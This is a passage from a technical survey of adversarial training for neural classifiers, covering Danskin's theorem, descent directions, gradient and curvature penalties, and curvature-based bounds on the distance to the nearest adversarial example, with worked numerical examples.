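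*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted formulas for how robust accuracy depends on network size and the amount of training data. The formulas imply that the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, chosen using the formulas, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point higher than the previous record.

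### Danskin's theorem

The parameter update needs a justification that the training loop itself doesn't provide. Write φ(θ) for the adversarial loss of one image. The δ that attains this maximum depends on θ. The update ignores this dependence and differentiates the loss at δₖ as if δₖ were a constant. The usual justification is a theorem that the mathematician John Danskin published in the 1960s. It has three main conditions:

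- S is compact, which for a set of perturbations means closed and bounded.
- For every δ in S, the loss is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇_θ ℓ(x + δ) is continuous in θ and δ together.

Under these conditions, φ has a well-defined slope in every direction h, equal to

φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers δ* of h · ∇_θ ℓ(x + δ*)

If the maximiser δ* is unique, φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇_θ ℓ(x + δ*). Finding δ*, holding it fixed and differentiating with respect to θ therefore gives the correct gradient.

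An example shows why the movement of δ* does not affect the derivative. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.5, the loss is highest at δ = 0.5, where it is 0.125. If θ rises to 0.6 with δ fixed, the loss rises to 0.175. Moving δ to the new maximizing value of 0.6 raises the loss only to 0.18. The direct effect of θ is 0.05, and the effect of moving δ is 0.005. If the change in θ is ten times smaller, the direct effect is ten times smaller but the effect of moving δ is a hundred times smaller, so moving δ contributes nothing to the derivative.

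### When several perturbations tie

When there are several maximisers, the negative gradient at one of them may not be a descent direction for φ, even if it isn't zero. Mądry and colleagues had made the stronger claim that it always is, as a corollary of the theorem, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false.

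The error is in the last line of the proof. Let h be the gradient at one of the maximisers. By Danskin's theorem, φ rises along h at a rate of at least ‖h‖², and the proof concludes that φ must fall along −h. This would follow if φ were differentiable. But φ can have a kink where maximisers tie, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at 0.

The function |θ| is a counterexample. If the loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, its maximum over δ is φ(θ) = |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the opposite direction raises φ. This isn't very worrying, because θ = 0 is already the minimum and no step could lower φ.

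It is more troubling if a good direction exists and the update misses it. Suppose that S contains only two perturbations, A with loss θ₁ and B with loss −2θ₁ + θ₂, so that

φ(θ) = max(θ₁, −2θ₁ + θ₂)

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 0. The gradient for A is (1, 0), so training on A moves θ along (−1, 0). After a step of length t, the loss on A is −t but the loss on B is 2t, so φ rises at rate 2 whatever the learning rate. Training on B moves θ along (2, −1), and φ again rises at rate 2 because the loss on A does. Averaging the two gradients doesn't lower φ either. However, both losses fall at rate 1 along (−1, −3).

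Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) to find such directions. It runs PGD from several starting points and computes the gradient with respect to θ at each resulting perturbation. It then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and moves θ in the opposite direction. In the example, the shortest average has weight 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, which gives (0.1, 0.3). Moving against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

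Exact ties are probably rare, since under Danskin's conditions φ is differentiable at almost every θ. But training takes steps of finite size, so a near tie can cause the same problem. At θ = (0.001, 0), A is the only maximiser and the negative gradient is a descent direction. A step of length 0.1 along it still raises φ from 0.001 to 0.198, because B becomes the maximiser almost immediately.

Near ties seem common in real networks. Mądry and colleagues found maxima that were far apart but had similar losses, as one would expect if near ties were common. Lecture slides by Volkan Cevher, a co-author of the Latorre and Robey papers, show a similar pattern: perturbations from different starting points stay well apart, while their losses concentrate around one value far above the clean loss. But a tie matters only if the gradients with respect to θ conflict. If lowering the loss on one perturbation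 also lowers it on the others, it makes little difference which one PGD finds.

### Whether every step has to descend

One reply to Latorre and colleagues is that training can work without lowering the loss at every step. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent doesn't always lower it either, because each batch gives only a rough estimate of the full gradient.

For a loss that is convex in θ, this reply can be proved. A subgradient of φ at θ is the slope of a linear function that equals φ at θ and never exceeds it elsewhere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of Danskin's theorem, which says that the subgradients of φ are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at its maximisers. The gradient at any single maximiser is therefore a subgradient. A step against it may raise φ, but a short enough step always brings θ closer to any chosen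 point where φ is lower. If the step sizes shrink suitably, θ therefore converges to a minimum, provided one exists.

The two-perturbation example is convex, so it can show this happening. Start at (0, 0) with a fixed step size of 0.1, always train on the perturbation with the higher loss, and choose A if they tie. Over ten steps, φ takes the values

0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0, −0.1

The first step makes things worse and progress is slow, but θ ends at (−0.1, −0.3), exactly where one DDi step of size 1 would have taken it. Seven of the ten steps trained on A and three on B, which matches the DDi weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Training on one maximiser at a time therefore still averaged over the maximisers, but over several steps instead of one.

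A neural network's loss isn't convex in θ, so a step against the gradient at a maximiser may take θ further from every good solution. Some weaker guarantees hold for losses that are smooth in θ, but they only ensure an approximately stationary point, which may not be a good one. They also require the inner problem to be solved almost exactly. Proofs that cover the inner and outer loops together often require much stronger assumptions. Huang and colleagues, for instance, analyse their method for a loss that is convex in θ and concave in δ.

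### Kinks and approximate maxima

Even with a single maximiser, most networks violate Danskin's conditions because they use activation functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks have zero volume, so training should never reach one. This is reasonable for a random δ, but PGD chooses δ to maximise the loss, and a maximum can occur exactly at a kink.

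A network with ReLUs can compute the loss −|δ − θ|. This loss is largest at δ = θ, as long as θ is within the budget, so φ is always 0 and its derivative is 0. But if PGD stops at a δ slightly less than θ, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is −1, and if it stops slightly above θ, the derivative is 1. The error stays the same size however close δ gets to θ without reaching it. This example doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way.

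*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) discusses a more general form of the theorem that allows kinks. This form still requires at least one exact maximiser to give a valid subgradient. In one of the paper's examples, the gradient computed at a point that isn't the maximiser is zero, so gradient descent stops before reaching a minimum.

PGD rarely finds an exact maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, and relies instead on the fact that adversarial training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues offer a partial argument. If PGD stops at a local maximum, that point is the maximum over some smaller set S′ around it, so the theorem can be applied to S′. The update then makes progress against an adversary confined to S′, and the loss at that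 adversarial example should fall. But S′ changes at every step, and nothing guarantees progress against the full set S.

If adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss, the inner maximisation gets easier as training proceeds, and these problems should matter less. When the loss is nearly linear within the budget, it usually has one clear maximiser, near x + ε sign(g), which PGD finds easily. Mądry and colleagues note that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

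### Does a better descent direction help?

Experimental results so far are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD training early on, and was more stable, in the networks the theory covers, which have smooth activations and no batch normalisation. (Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages over the whole batch, so one image's loss also depends on the other images.) With ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and they say current theory can't explain why.

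*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tried DDi on text classifiers, applying PGD to the vectors that represent the words. On film reviews, an ordinary classifier kept about 20% accuracy against an attack that swaps words for synonyms, and the DDi version kept 61%. Most of this gain came from gradient masking. DDi rescales every update to the same length, which made the classifier almost 100% confident in its answers, right or wrong, so the attacker could not tell which word swaps were working. After the attacker rescaled the logits to undo this, accuracy fell to 23%.

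That version used three PGD steps to find each perturbation. With five steps, the DDi classifier kept 31% after the same correction, compared with 25% for ordinary PGD training. However, the DDi figure varied by several points between runs.

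## From the worst-case loss to gradient and curvature penalties

PGD finds a bad perturbation for one image at a time, which doesn't reveal much about what kind of model adversarial training favours. For small budgets, one can instead use a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near x with a polynomial in δ whose maximum can often be written down. The adversarial loss then becomes the ordinary loss plus extra terms, and minimising it over θ penalises whatever those terms measure. The largest extra term measures the size of the input gradient. The next involves curvature, and much of the theoretical support for the curvature view comes from it.

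### The gradient penalty

The derivation of the gradient term has four steps:

1. Write the loss as ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g·δ + R(δ), where R is whatever the linear part misses. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, then |R(δ)| is at most ½L‖δ‖₂².
2. Maximise the linear part. As with a loss that is exactly linear, the maximum of g·δ is ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ stands for the dual norm (‖g‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget and ‖g‖₁ under an ℓ∞ budget).
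3. Put R back. Adding R can't move the maximum by more than the largest value of |R|, which is ½Lε² under an ℓ2 budget.
4. Average over the data.

The result is

E[ max ℓ(x + δ) ] = E[ ℓ(x) ] + ε E[ ‖g‖ ] + O(ε²)

where O(ε²) is an error of at most some constant times ε². Under an ℓ∞ budget the constant can be much larger, because δ can have a squared length of up to dε² for an image with d inputs.

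García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks*, prove a more general version, in which the adversary shifts the whole data distribution by a limited amount. They show that if one constant bounds the second derivatives for every θ, minimizing either objective brings the other within order ε² of its minimum. The two solutions could still be quite different networks, because the result only compares the values of the objectives. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, assume only that the gradient is uniformly continuous and reach the weaker conclusion that the error shrinks faster than ε.

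The penalty itself is older than both proofs. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, started from the min-max problem, kept only the linear part of the loss and solved for the worst perturbation under any ℓp budget:

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p = 2, the perturbation is a step along g, and as p goes to infinity it becomes FGSM. As p approaches 1, it concentrates on the one pixel value whose derivative is largest in magnitude. In each case the loss rises by ε‖g‖_q, so training on these perturbations approximately adds that amount as a penalty.

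Lyu and colleagues were mostly interested in ordinary accuracy, and they measured robustness only against random noise. On MNIST, a network without the penalty made 94 errors on 10,000 clean test images. FGSM training reduced this to 84, and training with the p = 2 perturbation reduced it to 78.

They also trained on perturbed images rather than on the penalty. Training on the penalty requires differentiating g, which is already a derivative, with respect to θ. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) describes how earlier attempts used approximations for this step, and gives an efficient backpropagation algorithm for a wide range of gradient penalties. Penalising the input gradient goes back at least to 1991, when Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed "double backpropagation" to make networks generalise better.

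Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the connection to double backpropagation explicit. They considered training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with FGSM. The average of ℓ and ℓ + ε‖g‖ is ℓ + (ε/2)‖g‖, so the mixture halves the penalty.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested the correspondence by training many networks with the same CIFAR-10 architecture, using gradient penalties, perturbed images or PGD at a range of strengths. Vulnerability varied with the strength of the penalty in almost the same way as with the size of the matching perturbation. All of the methods, including PGD, gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. They concluded that adversarial vulnerability depends largely on the gradients of the loss.

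That conclusion is for a small attack budget, which let each value change by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. At the usual 8/255, curvature counts about six times as much relative to the gradient, because the curvature term grows with ε² and the gradient term with ε. But gradient penalties can do well at larger budgets too. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used a gradient penalty alone on a network with smooth activations and reached 51.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training.

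In a linear model, the loss depends on x only through a score w·x, so g is w times the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the penalty is ε‖w‖₁ times the average size of that derivative. Xie and Huo compare this to the lasso, a statistical method that penalises ‖w‖₁ and tends to set unneeded weights to exactly zero. They prove that ℓ∞ adversarial training can also set unneeded weights to exactly zero for large samples, if the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Unlike the lasso's penalty, the adversarial penalty also depends on how well the model fits, and it shrinks as the predictions become more confident and correct.

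### The curvature term

Keeping one more term of the expansion gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Take an ℓ2 budget and suppose g isn't zero. The best step for the linear part is εĝ, where ĝ = g/‖g‖₂ is the gradient rescaled to length 1. Substituting it into the quadratic gives

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₂ + (ε²/2) ĝᵀHĝ

The step εĝ is accurate enough here, even though it is the best step only for the linear part and not for the quadratic. Turning the step away from ĝ by a small angle φ lowers the gradient term by about ε‖g‖₂φ²/2, while the curvature term can rise by an amount proportional to ε²φ. The best φ is then proportional to ε, and the net gain is only of order ε³.

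We can check the formula on the two-variable function from earlier, which has g = (3, 4) and Hessian rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). Here ĝ = (0.6, 0.8), and the curvature along it is 9.84. At ε = 0.1 the formula predicts a rise of 0.5 + 0.0492 = 0.5492, and the true maximum rise is 0.5493.

The new term measures curvature along the gradient and ignores curvature in every other direction. If H has eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors uᵢ of length 1, then

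ĝᵀHĝ = Σᵢ λᵢ (ĝ·uᵢ)²

so each eigenvalue counts only to the extent that its eigenvector lines up with g. The largest eigenvalue has no special role unless g happens to point along its eigenvector.

In real networks, the gradient g partly aligns with the top eigenvector u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured |ĝ·u| on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.90 after some further training on adversarial examples, whereas two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would give about 0.02. The top eigenvalue's weight in the curvature along g is the square of this alignment, so it is 18% for an image with an alignment of 0.43 and 81% for one with an alignment of 0.90. The largest eigenvalue is therefore a reasonable approximation to the curvature along g for the network trained on adversarial examples, but a poor one for the ordinary network, which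 is where training would start.

### The sign of the curvature term

The term is positive when the loss curves upwards along g, which makes the adversary's step more damaging, and negative when the loss curves downwards, which makes the step less damaging. The formula therefore favours a loss that bends downwards along g over a straight one.

Suppose the loss changes by δ − 5δ² in one dimension, so the slope at x is 1 and the curvature is −10. At ε = 0.05 the worst rise is 0.0375, compared with 0.05 for a straight line of the same slope. At ε = 0.3 the formula gives 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, but the worst rise can't be negative, because the adversary could always leave the image unchanged. The loss peaks at δ = 0.1, where it has risen by 0.05, and the formula's step of 0.3 goes well past that point. A model trained on the formula could keep lowering its value by making the curvature more negative,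 without becoming any more robust.

This possibility is more limited in networks with ReLU activations. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, cite a result that H has no negative eigenvalues at almost every input if the network uses ReLUs and cross-entropy. This is because the logits are linear in x between kinks, and cross-entropy is convex in the logits. But the loss can still turn downwards at a kink, as −|δ − θ| does in the earlier ReLU example, even though its curvature is zero on both sides of the peak. Curvature measured by comparing gradients a short distance apart, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do, can therefore be negative for such a network.

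### The ℓ∞ version

Under an ℓ∞ budget the best step for the linear part is εs, where s = sign(g), and the same substitution gives

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + (ε²/2) sᵀHs

For the two-variable function at ε = 0.1, this gives the rise of 0.8 found earlier. The direction is now s instead of g, and s has length √d instead of 1, so sᵀHs is d times the curvature along s. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each unit of curvature along s adds about 1.5 to the loss, compared with 0.125 for each unit along g under the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

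The ℓ∞ formula is exact for the quadratic if no entry of its gradient, g + Hδ, changes sign within the budget. Each coordinate then has a fixed best direction, regardless of the values of the others. For the two-variable function, this condition holds up to ε = 0.3.

The formula can fail when entries of g are zero or close to it. If g = (1, 0) and H is diagonal with entries 0 and 10, the loss rises by δ₁ + 5δ₂². The second entry of g is zero, but moving the second coordinate by ε in either direction adds 5ε² to the loss. The formula omits this term however small the budget is. For an image with 3,072 inputs, g is likely to have many near-zero entries, and the adversary's best choice for those entries depends on H.

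Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) point out in *SOAR* that finding the best combination of signs is hard in general, because maximising a quadratic under an ℓ∞ budget is NP-hard. They replace the ℓ∞ budget with the smallest ℓ2 budget that contains it, which has radius ε√d, or 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This gives an upper bound, in which the gradient term is ε√d‖g‖₂ instead of ε‖g‖₁. The two terms are equal if all entries of g have the same size, but the new one is 55 times larger if only one entry is non-zero. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts keep the ℓ∞ budget and search numerically for the δ that maximises the quadratic, in a few steps that each use the sign of g + Hδ.

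### When the best step leaves the gradient

The example with g = (1, 0) also shows what happens under an ℓ2 budget when ε isn't small. Again the loss rises by δ₁ + 5δ₂². The adversary gains by using its whole budget, so δ₂² = ε² − δ₁² and the rise is

δ₁ + 5(ε² − δ₁²)

This is largest at δ₁ = 0.1. If ε is at most 0.1, the adversary does best by putting the whole budget into δ₁, so it follows the gradient and the formula is exact. With a larger budget, it keeps δ₁ at 0.1 and uses the rest to move perpendicular to the gradient, where the slope is zero but the curvature is 10.

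At ε = 0.3 the best steps are (0.1, 0.283) and (0.1, −0.283), and the loss rises by 0.5. The formula for small ε still gives 0.3, because the curvature along g is zero. One can get an upper bound by maximising the two terms separately, as if a single step could point along the gradient and along the top eigenvector at once:

ε‖g‖₂ + (ε²/2) λmax

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue (or zero, if every eigenvalue is negative). This gives 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, which is too high because the two directions are at right angles. The bound is exact only if g points along the top eigenvector or is zero.

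The budget at which the adversary stops following the gradient direction depends on how steep the loss is. If g = (0.1, 0) instead, the switch happens at ε = 0.01. García Trillos and García Trillos also distinguish cases by the size of the gradient relative to the budget. If the gradient is large, the curvature along g is what matters. If it is much smaller than the budget, the gradient term hardly matters and the loss rises by about (ε²/2)λmax. When the two are comparable, they find no usable formula, although a computer can still find the maximum for one image if H is known. In a short MNIST experiment, they added the curvature along g to a gradient penalty, and accuracy under attack barely changed, from 23.1% to 22.9%.

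Ma and colleagues describe a linear regression model whose inputs have many coordinates, but in the data only the first one varies and the others are always zero. Training starts from random weights and leaves the weights on the unused coordinates unchanged. The trained model predicts every target perfectly, so the squared-error loss and its gradient are zero at every data point, but an adversary can still increase the loss by perturbing the unused coordinates.

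Suppose the model has 3,071 unused coordinates, each with a weight of size 0.01, and the budget is 8/255 per coordinate. Moving every unused coordinate in the worst direction shifts the prediction by 0.96 and raises the loss, ½(prediction − target)², from 0 to 0.46. A gradient penalty would be zero here, because the gradient is zero where the loss is zero. The whole increase comes from the curvature term.

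### Squared eigenvalues are a further step

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from a different penalty, the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which they choose because it pushes all the eigenvalues towards zero. The sum includes curvature in every direction, regardless of its sign. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that their own penalty for the small-gradient case counts only positive curvature, since an adversary can use only positive curvature to increase the loss.

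The table compares these measures for three Hessians, all with g = (1, 0) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Each Hessian is zero apart from the diagonal entries shown.

| Diagonal of H | Curvature along g | λmax | Sum of squared eigenvalues | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 0, 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| −10, 0 | −10 | 0 | 100 | 0.05 |

With no curvature, the loss would rise by 0.10. The squared penalty is the same in all three cases, but the adversarial loss differs by a factor of three. For a model with the third Hessian, removing the curvature without changing the gradient would increase its adversarial loss.

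The squared penalty is still useful because no eigenvalue can be larger than the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues. A small sum therefore forces λmax to be small, and the upper bound on the damage is then roughly the gradient term. But the curvature term can be small without low curvature in every direction, so the expansion doesn't imply that adversarial training must flatten the loss in all directions. If it does so in practice, something else must contribute, such as budgets large enough for the adversary to move away from the gradient direction, or a tendency of networks to change their curvature in many directions together.

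### Random noise has a different effect

Replacing the adversary with random noise changes which part of H matters. Let δ have independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance σ². The gradient term averages to zero, because g·δ is as likely to be negative as positive. In the quadratic term, the products of different entries average to zero and each squared entry averages to σ². This leaves

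E[ ℓ(x + δ) ] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives this short derivation for an arbitrary loss. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) describes the trace penalty as already well established, and credits it to work from the mid-1990s.

Noise is comparable to an ℓ2 adversary when its typical length is ε, which means σ² = ε²/d. The noise term is then ε²/2 times the average eigenvalue. If the Hessian at a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 10, with g along its eigenvector, and the other 3,071 are zero, noise of length 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.0004 on average. An adversarial perturbation of the same length raises it by 1.25 through the curvature term, and the gradient term adds to that.

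Lyu and colleagues also substituted εĝ into the quadratic, but concluded instead that the resulting term resembles the trace penalty from noise. They reached this conclusion by replacing H with ggᵀ, a version of the Gauss-Newton approximation. This matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector g, so its curvature along g equals its trace. For other Hessians the two can be very different. If g = (1, 0) and H has diagonal entries 0 and 10, the curvature along g is 0 and the trace is 10.

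The trace can also be negative. For a squared-error loss, *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) splits the noise penalty into two parts. One contains the squared slopes of the network's output, and the other multiplies the output's second derivatives by the residual, the difference between output and target. The residual part has no lower limit, so Bishop considered the full penalty unsuitable for training.

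He then showed that the residual part drops out for small noise. At the minimum, a flexible enough network outputs the average target for each input, so positive and negative residuals cancel and only the penalty on squared slopes remains. He derived a similar result for cross-entropy.

The cancellation doesn't carry over to an adversary who sees the label. Suppose an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes and the model assigns each a probability of ½. The gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions and average to zero. But the adversary reverses its step when the label changes, so the full size of the gradient counts toward the penalty for both labels.

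### A model with an exact answer

For a linear logistic model one can calculate the adversarial loss exactly and see how much of it each term captures. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and call m = y(w·x) the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), and the probability of the true class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). An adversary can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖, again using the dual norm, so the exact adversarial loss is

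ln(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖)))

The derivatives at x are g = −(1 − p)yw and H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, and the expansion becomes

ℓ(x) + (1 − p) ε‖w‖ + ½ p(1 − p) (ε‖w‖)²

With a margin of 2, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.88 and the clean loss is 0.127. The table shows the adversarial loss for two values of ε‖w‖.

| ε‖w‖ | With gradient term | With gradient and curvature terms | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
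| 1 | 0.246 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.13 |

When ε‖w‖ is 1, the adversary can't change the answer. The gradient term accounts for 64% of the increase in loss, and adding the curvature term brings this to 92%. When ε‖w‖ is 4, the margin falls to −2 and the answer is wrong. The gradient term then accounts for only 24% of the increase, and the two terms together account for 66%. The curvature term is now larger than the gradient term, but still too small to make up the rest of the increase.

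The expansion underestimates the worst-case loss because it uses the curvature at x, where the model is already fairly confident. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.105 at a margin of 2 but rises to 0.25 at a margin of 0, which the adversary has to cross to change the answer. Ma and colleagues describe the same problem for more confident predictions, where the loss is almost flat around x, so its derivatives there are a poor guide to how steeply it rises further away.

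In this model, H has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is parallel to g. The curvature along g, the largest eigenvalue and the trace are therefore equal, so the penalties no longer differ. Shrinking w while holding the margin fixed reduces both the slope and the curvature of the loss, so a more robust model of this kind has a flatter loss whether or not the flatness made it robust.

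## How curvature limits the distance to the nearest adversarial example

The Taylor expansion gives the rise in loss for a fixed perturbation budget. Fixing the rise instead and finding the smallest perturbation that achieves it gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a theorem about this distance for a two-class model, using the ℓ2 norm and treating the loss as exactly quadratic around x. Their theorem is the most direct theoretical argument that low curvature makes a model robust.

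### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses five quantities:

- t is the loss at which the answer changes. For cross-entropy with two classes, t = ln 2.
- c = t − ℓ(x) is the slack, the amount by which the loss has to rise. The model classifies x correctly, so c is at least 0.
- g is the input gradient at x.
- ν is the largest eigenvalue of H, which the theorem assumes isn't negative.
- u is the eigenvector of length 1 that belongs to ν.

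Let r be the length of the shortest perturbation that raises the quadratic to t. Then

(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ r ≤ (|g·u|/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

For the lower bound, let δ be the shortest perturbation. It raises the quadratic by at least c, so g·δ + ½δᵀHδ ≥ c. The first term is at most ‖g‖r and the second is at most ½νr², so

‖g‖r + ½νr² ≥ c

Solving for r gives the left-hand side of the theorem.

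For the upper bound, it is enough to find one perturbation that raises the quadratic by c, because the shortest such perturbation can't be longer. A step of length α along u or −u, whichever doesn't point against the gradient, raises the quadratic by α|g·u| + ½να². This increase reaches c when α equals the right-hand side.

With c = ‖g‖ = 1 and no curvature, the lower bound on the distance is 1. It falls to 0.67 at ν = 1.5, 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. For very large ν it is approximately √(2c/ν), so quadrupling the curvature roughly halves the bound.

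Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give simpler bounds:

c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³ ≤ r ≤ c/|g·u|

The simpler bounds are much weaker. In the same example, the lower bound reaches zero at ν = 0.5 and is −7 at ν = 4, which is useless because a distance is never negative. It comes from replacing √(1 + z) with 1 + z/2 − z²/2. The sharper 1 + z/2 − z²/8 would also be valid, but it still gives −1 at ν = 4. The simpler upper bound doesn't contain ν, so it can't show that curvature matters.

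### How close the bounds are

The two bounds are equal when g is parallel to u. The table gives both bounds for the average alignments |ĝ·u| of the two CIFAR-10 networks, which are 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning (further training on adversarial examples). Again c = ‖g‖ = 1, and the first row is the limit as ν goes to 0.

| ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, alignment 0.90 | Upper bound, alignment 0.43 |
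|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the bounds approximately tight, which seems right for the fine-tuned network, at least for a typical image. For the original network, whether they are tight depends on the curvature ν. When ν is large, most of the rise in the loss comes from the curvature term and the alignment makes little difference.

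The table also shows that the upper bound falls as g and u become more aligned. Fine-tuning increased their alignment, which by itself would tend to help the adversary.

For the same reason, a model with a larger ν can be more robust. Let g = (1, 0) and c = 1. If H has diagonal entries 3 and 0, the curvature is along the gradient and the shortest perturbation has length 0.55. If the entries are 0 and 4, ν is larger, but the curvature is perpendicular to the gradient and the shortest perturbation has length 0.66.

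### Whether low curvature causes robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that small curvature is beneficial when the other parameters stay fixed. But training changes the slack c and the gradient g as well as the curvature ν. Starting from c = ‖g‖ = 1 and ν = 4, halving the curvature raises the lower bound on the distance from 0.50 to 0.62, and halving the size of the gradient raises it to 0.59. The researchers report the curvature and the alignment before and after fine-tuning, but not the slack or the size of the gradient. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much of the added robustness came from lower curvature.

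Curvature can also fall without any gain in robustness. In the linear logistic model with ‖w‖ = 1, an image with a margin of 2 is at distance 2 from the decision boundary, since the distance is the margin divided by ‖w‖. Dividing w by ten reduces the curvature from 0.105 to 0.0025, a factor of 42, but doesn't move the boundary, so the distance is still 2. The gradient and the slack also shrink, by factors of 2.6 and 6, and the effects of the three changes on the distance cancel.

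Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, use this cancellation to explain why one form of defensive distillation fails. That defence divides the logits by a constant, which makes the gradients small but also pushes the class probabilities towards equality, so the slack disappears. They prove that an image has no adversarial example closer than ε if

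ε‖g‖ + ω(ε) ≤ c

where ‖g‖ is the dual norm and ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within a distance ε of any image. A large slack, a small gradient and a small linearisation error are together enough for robustness, and low curvature only provides the last of these. The condition also covers ReLU networks, since it needs no second derivatives. In practice, Finlay and Oberman estimate ω by sampling, so their computed distances aren't guarantees.

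There is some evidence that the curvature of the loss and robustness are correlated across changes in architecture. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied the curvature of the activation function and found that networks were most robust when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. A normalised measure of the diagonal of the loss Hessian was also lowest in that range. When the activations were flatter than this, the loss was more curved by the same measure and the networks were less robust. These results fit the curvature view, but they only show a correlation.

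### Turning the lower bound into a guarantee

The theorem also assumes that its quadratic approximation of the loss is exact. In the logistic model, g is parallel to u, so the two bounds agree and the theorem gives a single distance. With ‖w‖ = 1 and a margin of 2, the theorem gives 2.34, while the true distance is 2. With a margin of 4, it gives 7.78, while the true distance is 4. The theorem's "lower bound" can therefore be well above the true distance, again because the curvature at x is lower than the curvature nearer the boundary.

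The remedy is to let ν bound the largest eigenvalue at every point within some distance R of x. By Taylor's theorem,

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀH′δ

where H′ is the Hessian at some point between x and x + δ. This is exact, and δᵀH′δ is at most ν‖δ‖² anywhere in the ball. The proof of the lower bound then applies to the true loss. No perturbation shorter than both R and the lower bound can change the answer. This also works with more than two classes, because a wrong answer always has a loss of at least ln 2. The upper bound doesn't carry over in the same way, since the loss can pass ln 2 while the answer is still correct.

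Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee of this kind for any ℓp norm. They work with the logit margin f, the true class's logit minus another class's, which is positive when the model prefers the true class. If K is the largest norm of f's Hessian within a distance R, any adversarial perturbation has a length of at least

min( R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½RK) )

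and one can choose the R that makes this largest. If K is the same for every R, the best choice satisfies ‖∇f(x)‖R + ½KR² = f(x), which is the equation behind the theorem's lower bound, with f(x) as the slack.

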